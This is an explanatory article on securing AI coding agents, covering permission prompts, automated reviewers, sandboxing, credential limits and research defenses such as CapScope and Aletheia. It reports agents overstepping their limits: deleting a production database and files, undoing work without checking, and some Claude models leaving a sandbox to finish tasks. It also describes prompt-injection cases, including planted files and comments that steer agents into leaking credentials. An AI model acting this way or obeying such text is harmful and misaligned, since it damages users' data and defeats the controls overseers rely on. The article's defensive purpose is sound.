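# Running AI Coding Agents Safely: Hardening Systems, Writing Documentation While a Model Is Available, and Keeping Fallbacks

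## What coding agents do and what can fail around them

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call online services. A developer describes a result in ordinary language, such as a repaired bug or a new feature, and the agent works towards it in many small steps, sometimes for hours and sometimes with nobody watching. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor code editor. Such agents already do a good deal of everyday software work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that five leading agents opened within six months.

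A coding agent runs code itself, whereas older AI tools suggested code for a person to run. The agent usually has the same access as the developer who started it, so its mistakes affect real files and sometimes live services. Its users also depend on an outside company to keep the model available. They therefore face three kinds of failure: the agent does damage during ordinary work, an outsider attacks, or the model behind the agent changes or becomes unavailable.

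### One bug fix, followed through the loop

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents have spread on GitHub, defines an agent as a language model in a loop, with access to tools and a goal to complete. The model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into action. It supplies the model's tools, passes on its actions and applies permission rules. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses. The simplest has about 100 lines and a single tool, which runs shell commands. The larger ones mostly add safety controls, error recovery, cost management and support for extensions.

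UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, gives the example of a command-line program that crashes on an empty search. The developer starts the agent in the project's directory and tells it that an empty search should print no results instead of crashing.

The harness sends the model much more than that sentence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness adds: standing instructions, a description of every available tool, the folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, and its working directory. Rules for the project usually come from a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session.

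The model's reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. Here the reply might be a request to search the code for "empty_query". Before running the search, the harness can check the request against permission rules, validate its arguments, or stop and ask a person. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes these gates. If the request passes, the harness runs the search as an ordinary process on the developer's machine and adds the output to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model and waits for the next reply.

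On the next pass, the model calls a tool to run the tests for empty searches and gets back a report of failures. It then makes further calls to read the relevant file, edit it, list what changed, and run a style check, a type check and the full test suite. In UT Austin's slides, one typed prompt of this sort involves six separate processes. The loop ends when a reply contains only a message to the developer that the crash is fixed, with no tool call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds the same broad cycle in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw.

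Nothing on disk changes until the harness runs a tool, so a permission prompt or a blocking rule can act between the request and its execution on every pass of the loop.

An agent's closing message is weak evidence that the work is done. UT Austin's slides direct students to the changed lines and the test output instead, and describe an experiment by the software company LangChain, whose agent tended to write a solution, reread it and stop. Engineers kept the same model but rebuilt the harness and, among other changes, required the agent to run real checks before finishing. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5, and the required checks contributed most to the gain.

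An agent can also lose instructions during a long session. The conversation grows with every pass, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness eventually replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a developer typed "leave the customer database alone" at nine in the morning, those words may be gone by noon. A context file lasts longer because the harness keeps supplying it, but its rules still work only if the model follows them. Rules in the harness's own permission settings don't depend on the model following them.

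### Parts that fail or change separately

A coding agent depends on at least seven parts, and each can fail or be replaced while the others stay the same. When results get worse, however, users tend to blame "the AI" as though it were one thing.

| Part | An example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus | The developer can choose another |
| Model version | Opus 4.7, one particular release | The vendor issues new versions and retires old ones |
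| Vendor | Anthropic, whose servers run the model | Outages, prices, government orders |
| Harness | Claude Code, in some numbered release | Its maker, often by automatic update |
| Credentials | Keys and passwords within reach of the agent's commands | Whoever grants or withdraws them |
| Code | The search program and its tests | The agent and everyone else on the project |
| Live service | The running copy that customers use | Whoever deploys to it, or breaks into it |

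One company can hold several of these roles. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI make both models and harnesses, while Cursor began as a code editor.

The harness, the software around the model, can fail even when the model works properly. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. It had also added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one of its evaluations by about 3%. The API, which other programs use to reach the same models, was unaffected. Human and automated code review and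 several layers of tests all missed the idle-session bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause.

A fault in a vendor's servers can also make a model worse even if its version stays the same. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* records a case from August 2025, when a faulty upgrade of Anthropic's serving software made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. A pinned version (a named version that the vendor does not replace under the same name) would not have protected anyone, because the version had not changed.

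How much the harness matters in general is less clear than these incidents suggest. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested the same model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness from Alibaba, on 50 bug-fixing tasks, running each task twice per release. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant improvement over time. The two runs of a release disagreed on roughly one task in eight, and at that rate chance alone would spread the results of 35 repeats of a single release over about ten percentage points. The rise in cost is harder to attribute to chance. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors usually bill) per task, and the latest used about 668,000.

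In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three finished harnesses, then reran the same combinations to measure how much outcomes varied between identical runs. Changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same combination. The exceptions depended on the pairing of model and harness. For example, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. These results don't necessarily contradict LangChain's gain, because LangChain's engineers tuned their harness around the failures of one model on one benchmark. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also finds substantial effects that vary with the task and the component.

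A record of a good or bad result should name the harness release as well as the model version, because harnesses change quickly. Four of the five projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tracked put out ten or more releases a week, and most such tools update themselves or prompt the user to update. One bad run is poor grounds for blaming either the harness or the model.

### Development and production

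In the search example, the agent worked on a development copy, where people can safely break things. Production is the live system that real users and real data depend on. The agent's loop runs the same way in both, and a single password or an address in a settings file may determine which one it acts on. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal.

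*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian security outlet SecurityLab, describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 confused the production environment with the test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer had set no limits on the agent's permissions.

The tools for undoing an agent's work are weakest when the agent changes something other than files. Claude Code saves a checkpoint, a copy of a file's contents that the user can restore, before each edit. Anthropic states that checkpoints do not cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments. The user can reverse a botched fix to the search program with two keystrokes, but recovering a deleted production table requires a working backup made beforehand.

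### Three kinds of failure and what answers each

An agent can do damage during ordinary work, while trying to do what its user asked, even when there is no attacker and the model is available. The database above is one example. Another is the deletion of 48,000 files, which SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes to mishandled links between folders. The practices that address this failure are a person's approval before risky actions, least privilege (giving the agent only the access its present task needs), ways to undo what the agent did, and sandboxing. A sandbox is an environment, enforced by software outside the model, that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. It may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex supplies, while tools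 from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

Outside attackers can tamper with a coding agent, plant instructions in the text it reads, or bypass it and attack the software it helped build. anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Copies from Anthropic's own channels were clean, so the fault lay in how one harness reached its users. The same report describes a text file, planted in a Downloads folder, that was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a file, web page or tool result as an instruction. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* suggests that the exposure isn't limited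 to one maker. Users guard against these threats by checking where extensions come from, keeping secrets out of the agent's reach, and finding and fixing flaws in deployed code before someone exploits them.

The model behind a coding agent can change or become unavailable without warning. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer because of a US government order it had received that day (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). More often, a vendor announces a retirement date, or an upgrade changes behaviour that a project relied on. Sandboxes and backups do little in these cases. It helps to have documentation good enough for another model to work from, tasks with known correct results for testing that model, and a tested way to switch to a different version or vendor.

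One of these failures can lead to another. If a project suddenly has to switch to a weaker model, its agent is more likely to misread its tools and do damage during ordinary work, at a time when nobody has time to watch it. Some of the practices protect against more than one failure. For example, narrow access limits the harm from an agent that makes a mistake and from one that an attacker has hijacked.

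### The three-part advice and the disputes around it

Tim O'Reilly's *Stranded in the Slow Zone*, published on 24 July 2026 in O'Reilly Media's online magazine, O'Reilly Radar, sums this up at the end by telling readers to harden their systems, have the strongest model produce the documentation before they lose access to it, and keep their escape routes open. O'Reilly drew the lesson mainly from Gene Kim, a writer on software operations who lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a working session.

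The slogan is good but lopsided. Two of its three parts, documentation and escape routes, deal with losing a model, which is what happened to Kim. The third, "Harden your systems", has to cover everything else, including the agent's own mistakes and outside attacks, and the article does not explain what hardening involves.

People who accept all three parts still disagree about how to carry them out. To limit agents, some would have a person approve each risky step, others would rely on limits that apply regardless of the model's requests, and others would let the agent act freely wherever its actions can be undone. Which approach works best depends largely on whether people read what they approve and how much of an agent's work is reversible. Recent versions of Claude Code no longer ask for approval constantly. By default, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most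 actions in the background and blocks the dangerous ones.

Written instructions may be enough for a weaker model to run what a stronger one built, or the weaker model may be unable to recover from surprises no matter how good the instructions are.

During the conversation behind O'Reilly's article, a listener asked whether critical work should depend on a hosted model at all, when users could run a local one. Kim answered that governments might ban certain local models too. He relied instead on being able to switch agents, having moved from Claude Code to Codex with almost no effort. That is one person's experience of moving between two of the strongest agents available, and a project forced onto a weaker model could find the switch much harder.

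## The case for having a person approve what the agent does

The simplest way to limit a coding agent is to make it stop and ask before it does anything risky. This helps because the user may know things the agent doesn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. The request didn't identify the right job, but the user would probably have spotted a wrong name at once if the agent had asked.

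Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, make this argument more generally. Requests such as "fix this bug" are too vague to show which actions the user would accept. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model can't supply it. A prompt injection that compromises the agent may also compromise a second model that reviews its actions. A person who approves an action states their intent directly, so nobody has to infer it. Of the 21 agent products Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a task, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This last finding is out of date, because Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for most Claude Code subscribers four months later.

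The person is also accountable for the result. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, lets the automated reviewer handle most of his work but checks each action by hand when a session touches production. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says in Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published.

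### Prompts, rules and modes

A permission prompt shows the user a tool call and holds it until the user answers. The user can allow the action once, allow that kind of action from then on, or refuse. Rules settle some of these questions in advance. An allow rule skips the prompt, a deny rule blocks the action, and an ask rule always brings up the prompt. *Policy engine*, the documentation for such rules in Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, gives an example that denies any shell command beginning with "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. Because this rule matches the text of a command, it would not match a Python script that deletes the same folder.

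Modes set how much the agent may do without asking. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six for Claude Code. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and proposes a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything. In manual mode, it asks about individual actions. The acceptEdits mode allows file edits without approval, auto sends most decisions to the automated reviewer, and bypassPermissions turns off the prompts. The sixth, dontAsk, has to be set when the program starts. A project's settings file cannot put a user into auto or bypassPermissions, so a downloaded repository can't switch off the prompts. Codex has a read-only mode and a workspace-write mode, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent must request approval to exceed the limits of either.

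The harness enforces a deny rule, but the same words in a context file are only an instruction to the model. Anthropic's *debug your config* compares CLAUDE.md to guidance for a new teammate, and Wang and colleagues consider relying on such files no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. The word "rule" makes the difference easy to miss, because in Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* "rules" are text files of instructions for the model, some of which load only when the agent touches matching files.

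### How often people say yes

Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands, but users also try to avoid the prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

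Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

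The experiment probably understates what a careful owner would catch. The testers worked in a prepared environment with no data of their own to lose, and they lacked the knowledge of the project that makes a person's approval valuable. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, most testers missed dangerous commands that were meant to be obvious.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. If others do as Kunsman does and switch to manual approval for production work, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions however well people review the agent's actions.

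People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The short session or the plain-language prompts may have helped. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% overall. Not all of the excess actions were harmful, though, and most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight.

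### Reviewers that approve in the user's place

Vendors use automated reviewers to address approval fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness allows file reads and edits inside the project and sends riskier actions, including most shell commands, to a classifier. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a second stage reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so neither can sway it toward approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

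OpenAI's version reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration, 10,000 actions produce 720 such requests. The reviewer denies seven of them, and the agent stops to ask a person three times.

A reviewer can fail by approving a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. The vendors found low rates of both in their own tests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested newer versions of both products, along with Qwen Code, on 128 operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. The results were much worse than the vendors' own.

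| Reviewer and tester | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic | 17% of 52 real cases | 0.4% of 10,000 actions |
| Codex, Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

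Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

Yang and colleagues' figures are so high because their benchmark deliberately leaves the limits of each task unstated. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose files. The agent is allowed to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. Using stronger models as reviewers did not reliably help.

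This is good evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim that the person holds information the model lacks, but it doesn't show that the person should supply it one prompt at a time. When Yang and colleagues added a single sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, the reviewers wrongly approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions. Wrong blocks fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence included, none proposed an action outside the limits. The researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete, but real users will forget some limits.

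### When people misjudge what a control covers

Both prompts and rules depend on the user knowing which actions they cover. Yan's *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (November 2026) examines public reports of cases in which users lacked that knowledge. A script ranked 1,161 GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by how likely they were to describe a loss of control. Yan screened 106 issues, including 16 from an earlier search, and reconstructed 30 episodes.

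In 17 of the episodes, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In three, the user correctly understood an enforced control, but it still failed. In five, users treated a written instruction as if it were enforced, and in the other five, they did not know that the agent or tool could do what it did.

One of the three broken controls involved Gemini CLI. A developer wrote deny rules against deleting Git branches and other dangerous commands, then checked the tool's list, which showed 14 deny rules as active. The agent still deleted a local branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the tool loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands. The developer recovered the branch from a remote copy. Beyond checking the list, the developer could have done little except test a forbidden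 command on a branch that didn't matter.

The more common kind of failure is harder to detect. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subdirectories and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. Claude Code loaded them only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated file-reading tool, but in auto mode the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands. The agent therefore edited files without receiving the rules, and one command wrote an invisible character into a document. By the time the user noticed days later, the damaged file was in version control and the backups, and restoring from a backup brought the damage back. According to Anthropic's documentation, instruction files in subdirectories load on demand and do not appear in the list of what is loaded at the start, so checking that list probably would not have revealed the problem. Even if the rules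 had loaded, the model might have ignored them, because they were only instructions.

No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began. In nine episodes the user noticed during the action, in five after it ended but before it had further effects, and in 16 only after damage had occurred. Stopping the agent contained the problem fully in six cases and partly in eight. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" while the agent was making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work.

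These counts can't show how often approval fails. Yan chose cases for how much they could reveal (a purposive sample), and included only those where an agent crossed an expected boundary or a means of stopping or recovery failed. A user who read a prompt, saw the wrong target and refused would not qualify, so the count of zero for noticing in advance is largely a result of how Yan chose the cases. Yan also did all the coding alone, with an AI assistant proposing categories, and skipped a planned check of the coding's consistency. The last batch of issues Yan read still contained new kinds of fault. The study does show that a user can set up a control, check it and still be wrong about what it stops.

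### Fewer prompts that show more

Defenders of approval can accept most of this evidence and reply that vendors have been asking people the wrong questions. They would keep approval for the few irreversible actions and have each prompt show exactly what will change.

Some heavy users of automated review already do the first part. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every code review the agent writes for a colleague before it goes out, according to Vorwerck. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves. In its data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger questions. Some of that gap may instead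 exist because a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command.

Asking for approval less often won't be enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up.

The second part of the reply has better support. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean && make", a routine command for rebuilding a program. Depending on the contents of a separate file, the command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another, so someone who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and reports which files changed and what connections the command attempted. An approver then decides whether to keep the result.

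Wu and colleagues tried this on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Without the report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. The approver was a model, however, and a tired person might skim the report as quickly as the command.

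A trial run also can't safely include effects outside the isolated copy, such as a message to a customer or a change on a remote service. These actions are often irreversible, and irreversible actions are the ones that defenders of human approval most want a person to approve. The approval prompt has to specify the target and extent of the change in advance, and the person has to know whether both are right.

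## The case for limits enforced outside the model

A developer can decide what the agent can reach beforehand, instead of judging each action as it comes up, and have the operating system, the network or the service it calls refuse anything outside those limits. An agent with no credential for the production database can't delete the database, even if it misreads the task, follows a stranger's instructions or gets approval from a user who didn't read the request.

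Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have lowered the chance, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic would once have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and a year later that access was routine. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding unexpected ways to finish a task, and some Claude models have left a sandbox to do so.

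The same article describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so safeguards based on the user's intent provided no grounds for refusing it. Blocking either access to the credentials file or the outgoing connection would have prevented the transfer.

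### Prompt injection and the limits of training

A language model receives its user's request in the same body of text as everything it reads while working, and prompt injection exploits this. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, lists bug reports, review comments, README files, error messages, release notes and web pages among the places where an attacker can plant instructions.

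Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a model can't protect itself by ignoring all text that would change its behaviour, because error messages, for example, are supposed to change what the agent does next.

Vendors therefore train models to distrust instructions from such sources and add classifiers to detect them, which helps a great deal. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Even without adapting, an attack with a 0.1% chance of success has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Newer models may resist better, but training only changes how often a model requests a harmful action, not what the action can do once the harness runs it.

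### What each layer covers

An operating-system sandbox is the lightest of these limits. In Claude Code's version, shell commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they reach the internet through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination. According to Anthropic's documentation, each new domain must be approved by the user or, in auto mode, by the classifier. The limits also apply to every program a command starts, so a script that tries to delete files outside those folders fails even if no deny rule matches its text.

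File limits and network limits depend on each other, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits it could alter the system to regain network access.

Default sandbox settings leave gaps. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including keys in the home folder, unless the user denies access. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file tools, outside tool servers or hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically). If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user turns on a setting that makes this a hard failure. The code editor Zed has tighter network defaults and blocks all requests until the user allows them.

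Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine puts those other tools inside the boundary too. A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let code escape to the host. A program called gVisor reduces that risk by handling most kernel requests in place of the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a lightweight virtual machine can start in under 125 milliseconds, according to Anthropic.

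Stronger isolation has drawbacks. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and any startup fault made the product unusable. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the machine. And no container protects what the user puts in it, such as a writable project folder or a password.

A network allowlist names the domains an agent may contact, and it permits everything the agent can do at those domains. An outside party showed Anthropic that Cowork could upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account, because the proxy checked the destination and not the account. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own token.

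Credentials determine what the agent can do on the services it reaches. An agent that uses the developer's login can do whatever the developer can. Jarmak recommends giving it a separate identity and designing its read and write access independently. An agent diagnosing a failed release could read the logs and compare versions freely, but it would need a separately authorised token that expires after one call to roll the release back. No credential the agent can reach should allow it to delete backups or shorten how long they are kept. Checking this includes tracing indirect routes, because an agent that can't delete a backup itself may be able to assume a role that can.

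OWASP recommends temporary credentials limited to the current task. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential stays useful, but doesn't prevent misuse during the task. It is safer if the agent never holds the real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox can add it to each outgoing request instead. Claude Code's cloud sessions use such a proxy, which also checks that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. The agent can still do anything the proxy's rules allow, so the rules have to be narrow.

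### What penetration testers recommend

In 2025, a team at IBM Research ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on two proprietary agent products, one that helped developers resolve GitHub issues and one that let customers build their own agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team could run its own commands on the servers behind both.

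The GitHub assistant relied on user consent and a list of permitted commands, but both safeguards failed. Issue text could contain instructions that a person reading the page would not see, and some permitted commands could do more than the developers had realised. The containers behind both products were poorly isolated, and existing monitoring missed the activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

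Eykholt and colleagues recommend four kinds of control:

- **Sandboxing.** Treat all code the agent runs as untrusted. Run it under an unprivileged account, in a minimal container with no leftover secrets, and allow outgoing connections only to named destinations.
- **Fine-grained access.** Decide each use of a tool by its context, including who asked, who owns the repository and how sensitive the data is. A fixed role is too coarse.
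- **Checks on input and output.** Screen text before the agent reads it, test its tool requests against a fixed format and policy, and filter secrets out of its replies.
- **Logging.** Record the agent's reasoning, actions and results together, so that investigators can work out why it misbehaved.

The paper covers only two products and doesn't measure how much each control would have helped. The advice on isolation has the clearest support, because weak containers let a hijacked agent reach internal systems and other people's data. Screening protects less well, because an attacker can always word an instruction in a way the filter hasn't seen.

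### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

The controls described so far usually give one set of permissions to a whole task, but larger jobs often involve several agents that don't all need the same access. Suppose a coordinating agent sends one helper to run the tests and another to repair the code, and a tampered test prints an instruction to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. Because the repair requires editing source files, a policy written for the whole task would also let the test-running helper replace the key.

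*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. Before any agent reads the project, CapScope gives a model the user's request and the project's file names, but no file contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and sets it as a fixed upper limit on permissions for the task.

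Each permission pairs an effect (read, write or execute) with a scope, such as one folder or one command. When the coordinator delegates a step, it requests permissions for the helper, and CapScope drops any whose scope is not entirely within the ceiling. The harness keeps these permissions outside the conversation, so injected text can change what an agent requests but cannot raise the ceiling.

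Bouras and colleagues tested the system on five small Python repairs. They hid an unwanted instruction in one of five places, such as a README or the test output, and ran each combination three times under four permission schemes.

| Permission scheme | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed deny rules | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
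| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Fixed deny rules made almost no difference. They blocked familiar dangerous commands such as "rm -rf", but the injected actions looked like normal project work. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so the protection came from the permission check, not from a more cautious model. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the coordinator normally reads. Injected text can influence how the coordinator divides up the work, which may give a helper a permission it should not have.

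On average, runs with limits took more than twice as long as runs without them, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out write access that the repair needed. The experiment used one model and small programs, so a large migration could well produce more such omissions. CapScope also does not keep files confidential, and a permitted test command still runs whatever code the project contains, so CapScope needs a sandbox underneath.

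### Aletheia: testing whether requested access is needed

Context files such as AGENTS.md can also contain requests for access that a task doesn't require. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), named after the tool it presents, tests such requests by removing the access and checking whether the agent can still do the work.

In one example, a user asks the agent to rename a function in a shopping-cart program, and the project's context file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. A language model translates the file's instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, each with a different one removed. A file that requests *n* permissions therefore takes *n* + 1 runs. Each run begins from the same starting copy, and the context file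 stays unchanged.

Aletheia marks a permission as unnecessary if the finished program passes the same tests with and without it, and if removing it reduced the agent's access. The second condition is needed because permissions can overlap. Withdrawing permission for the archive doesn't test whether the agent needs the archive if another permission covers the whole folder. Aletheia flags the file if it finds even one unnecessary permission.

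Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. These results have limited generality because every run used the same model and the same task, renaming a function, which needs very little access. An instruction to publish a package would look excessive for that task but be essential for a release. An agent's failure without a permission is also weak evidence that the task requires it, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

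A flag is therefore a reason to read the file, but it doesn't prove an attack. At this price, a team could run the check on every proposed change to a context file. Shi and colleagues did not test users' own permission settings, which can also be too broad.

### One bug fix under tight limits

The search program that crashes on an empty query shows how these layers fit together. The agent has to repair the program, run its tests and open a pull request. The developer runs the whole agent in a container, with the needed packages already installed, and gives it these permissions:

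| Task | What the agent gets | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | A fresh copy of this repository | The developer's home folder and other projects |
| Edit the code | The source and test folders | Context files, Git hooks and deployment settings |
| Run the tests | An unprivileged account in the container | The developer's own machine |
| Use the network | The model vendor and a Git proxy | Every other address |
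| Push the fix | One new branch | The main branch and other repositories |
| Open the pull request | A tool outside the container, for that branch only | Merging, deployment and production |

The proxy and the pull-request tool hold the real GitHub token. The agent receives a temporary credential that works only with them and expires when the task ends.

Suppose a stranger has added a comment to the bug report asking whoever fixes the crash to send the developer's cloud key to an outside address, and the model obeys. The agent tries to open the key file and fails because the file does not exist inside the container. The file boundary stops the attempt before the network limit is needed.

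If someone had saved a key in the repository, the agent could read it and would then try to contact the outside address, but the network proxy would refuse the connection. In either case, the outcome doesn't depend on the model recognising the comment as an attack.

The agent can still leak data through a pull request, because a pull request carries text from the container to other people. The developer should keep secrets out of the repository and have the proxy scan each push for them. These limits also don't block harmful repairs, because the agent has permission to edit the source, so someone still has to review the changed lines.

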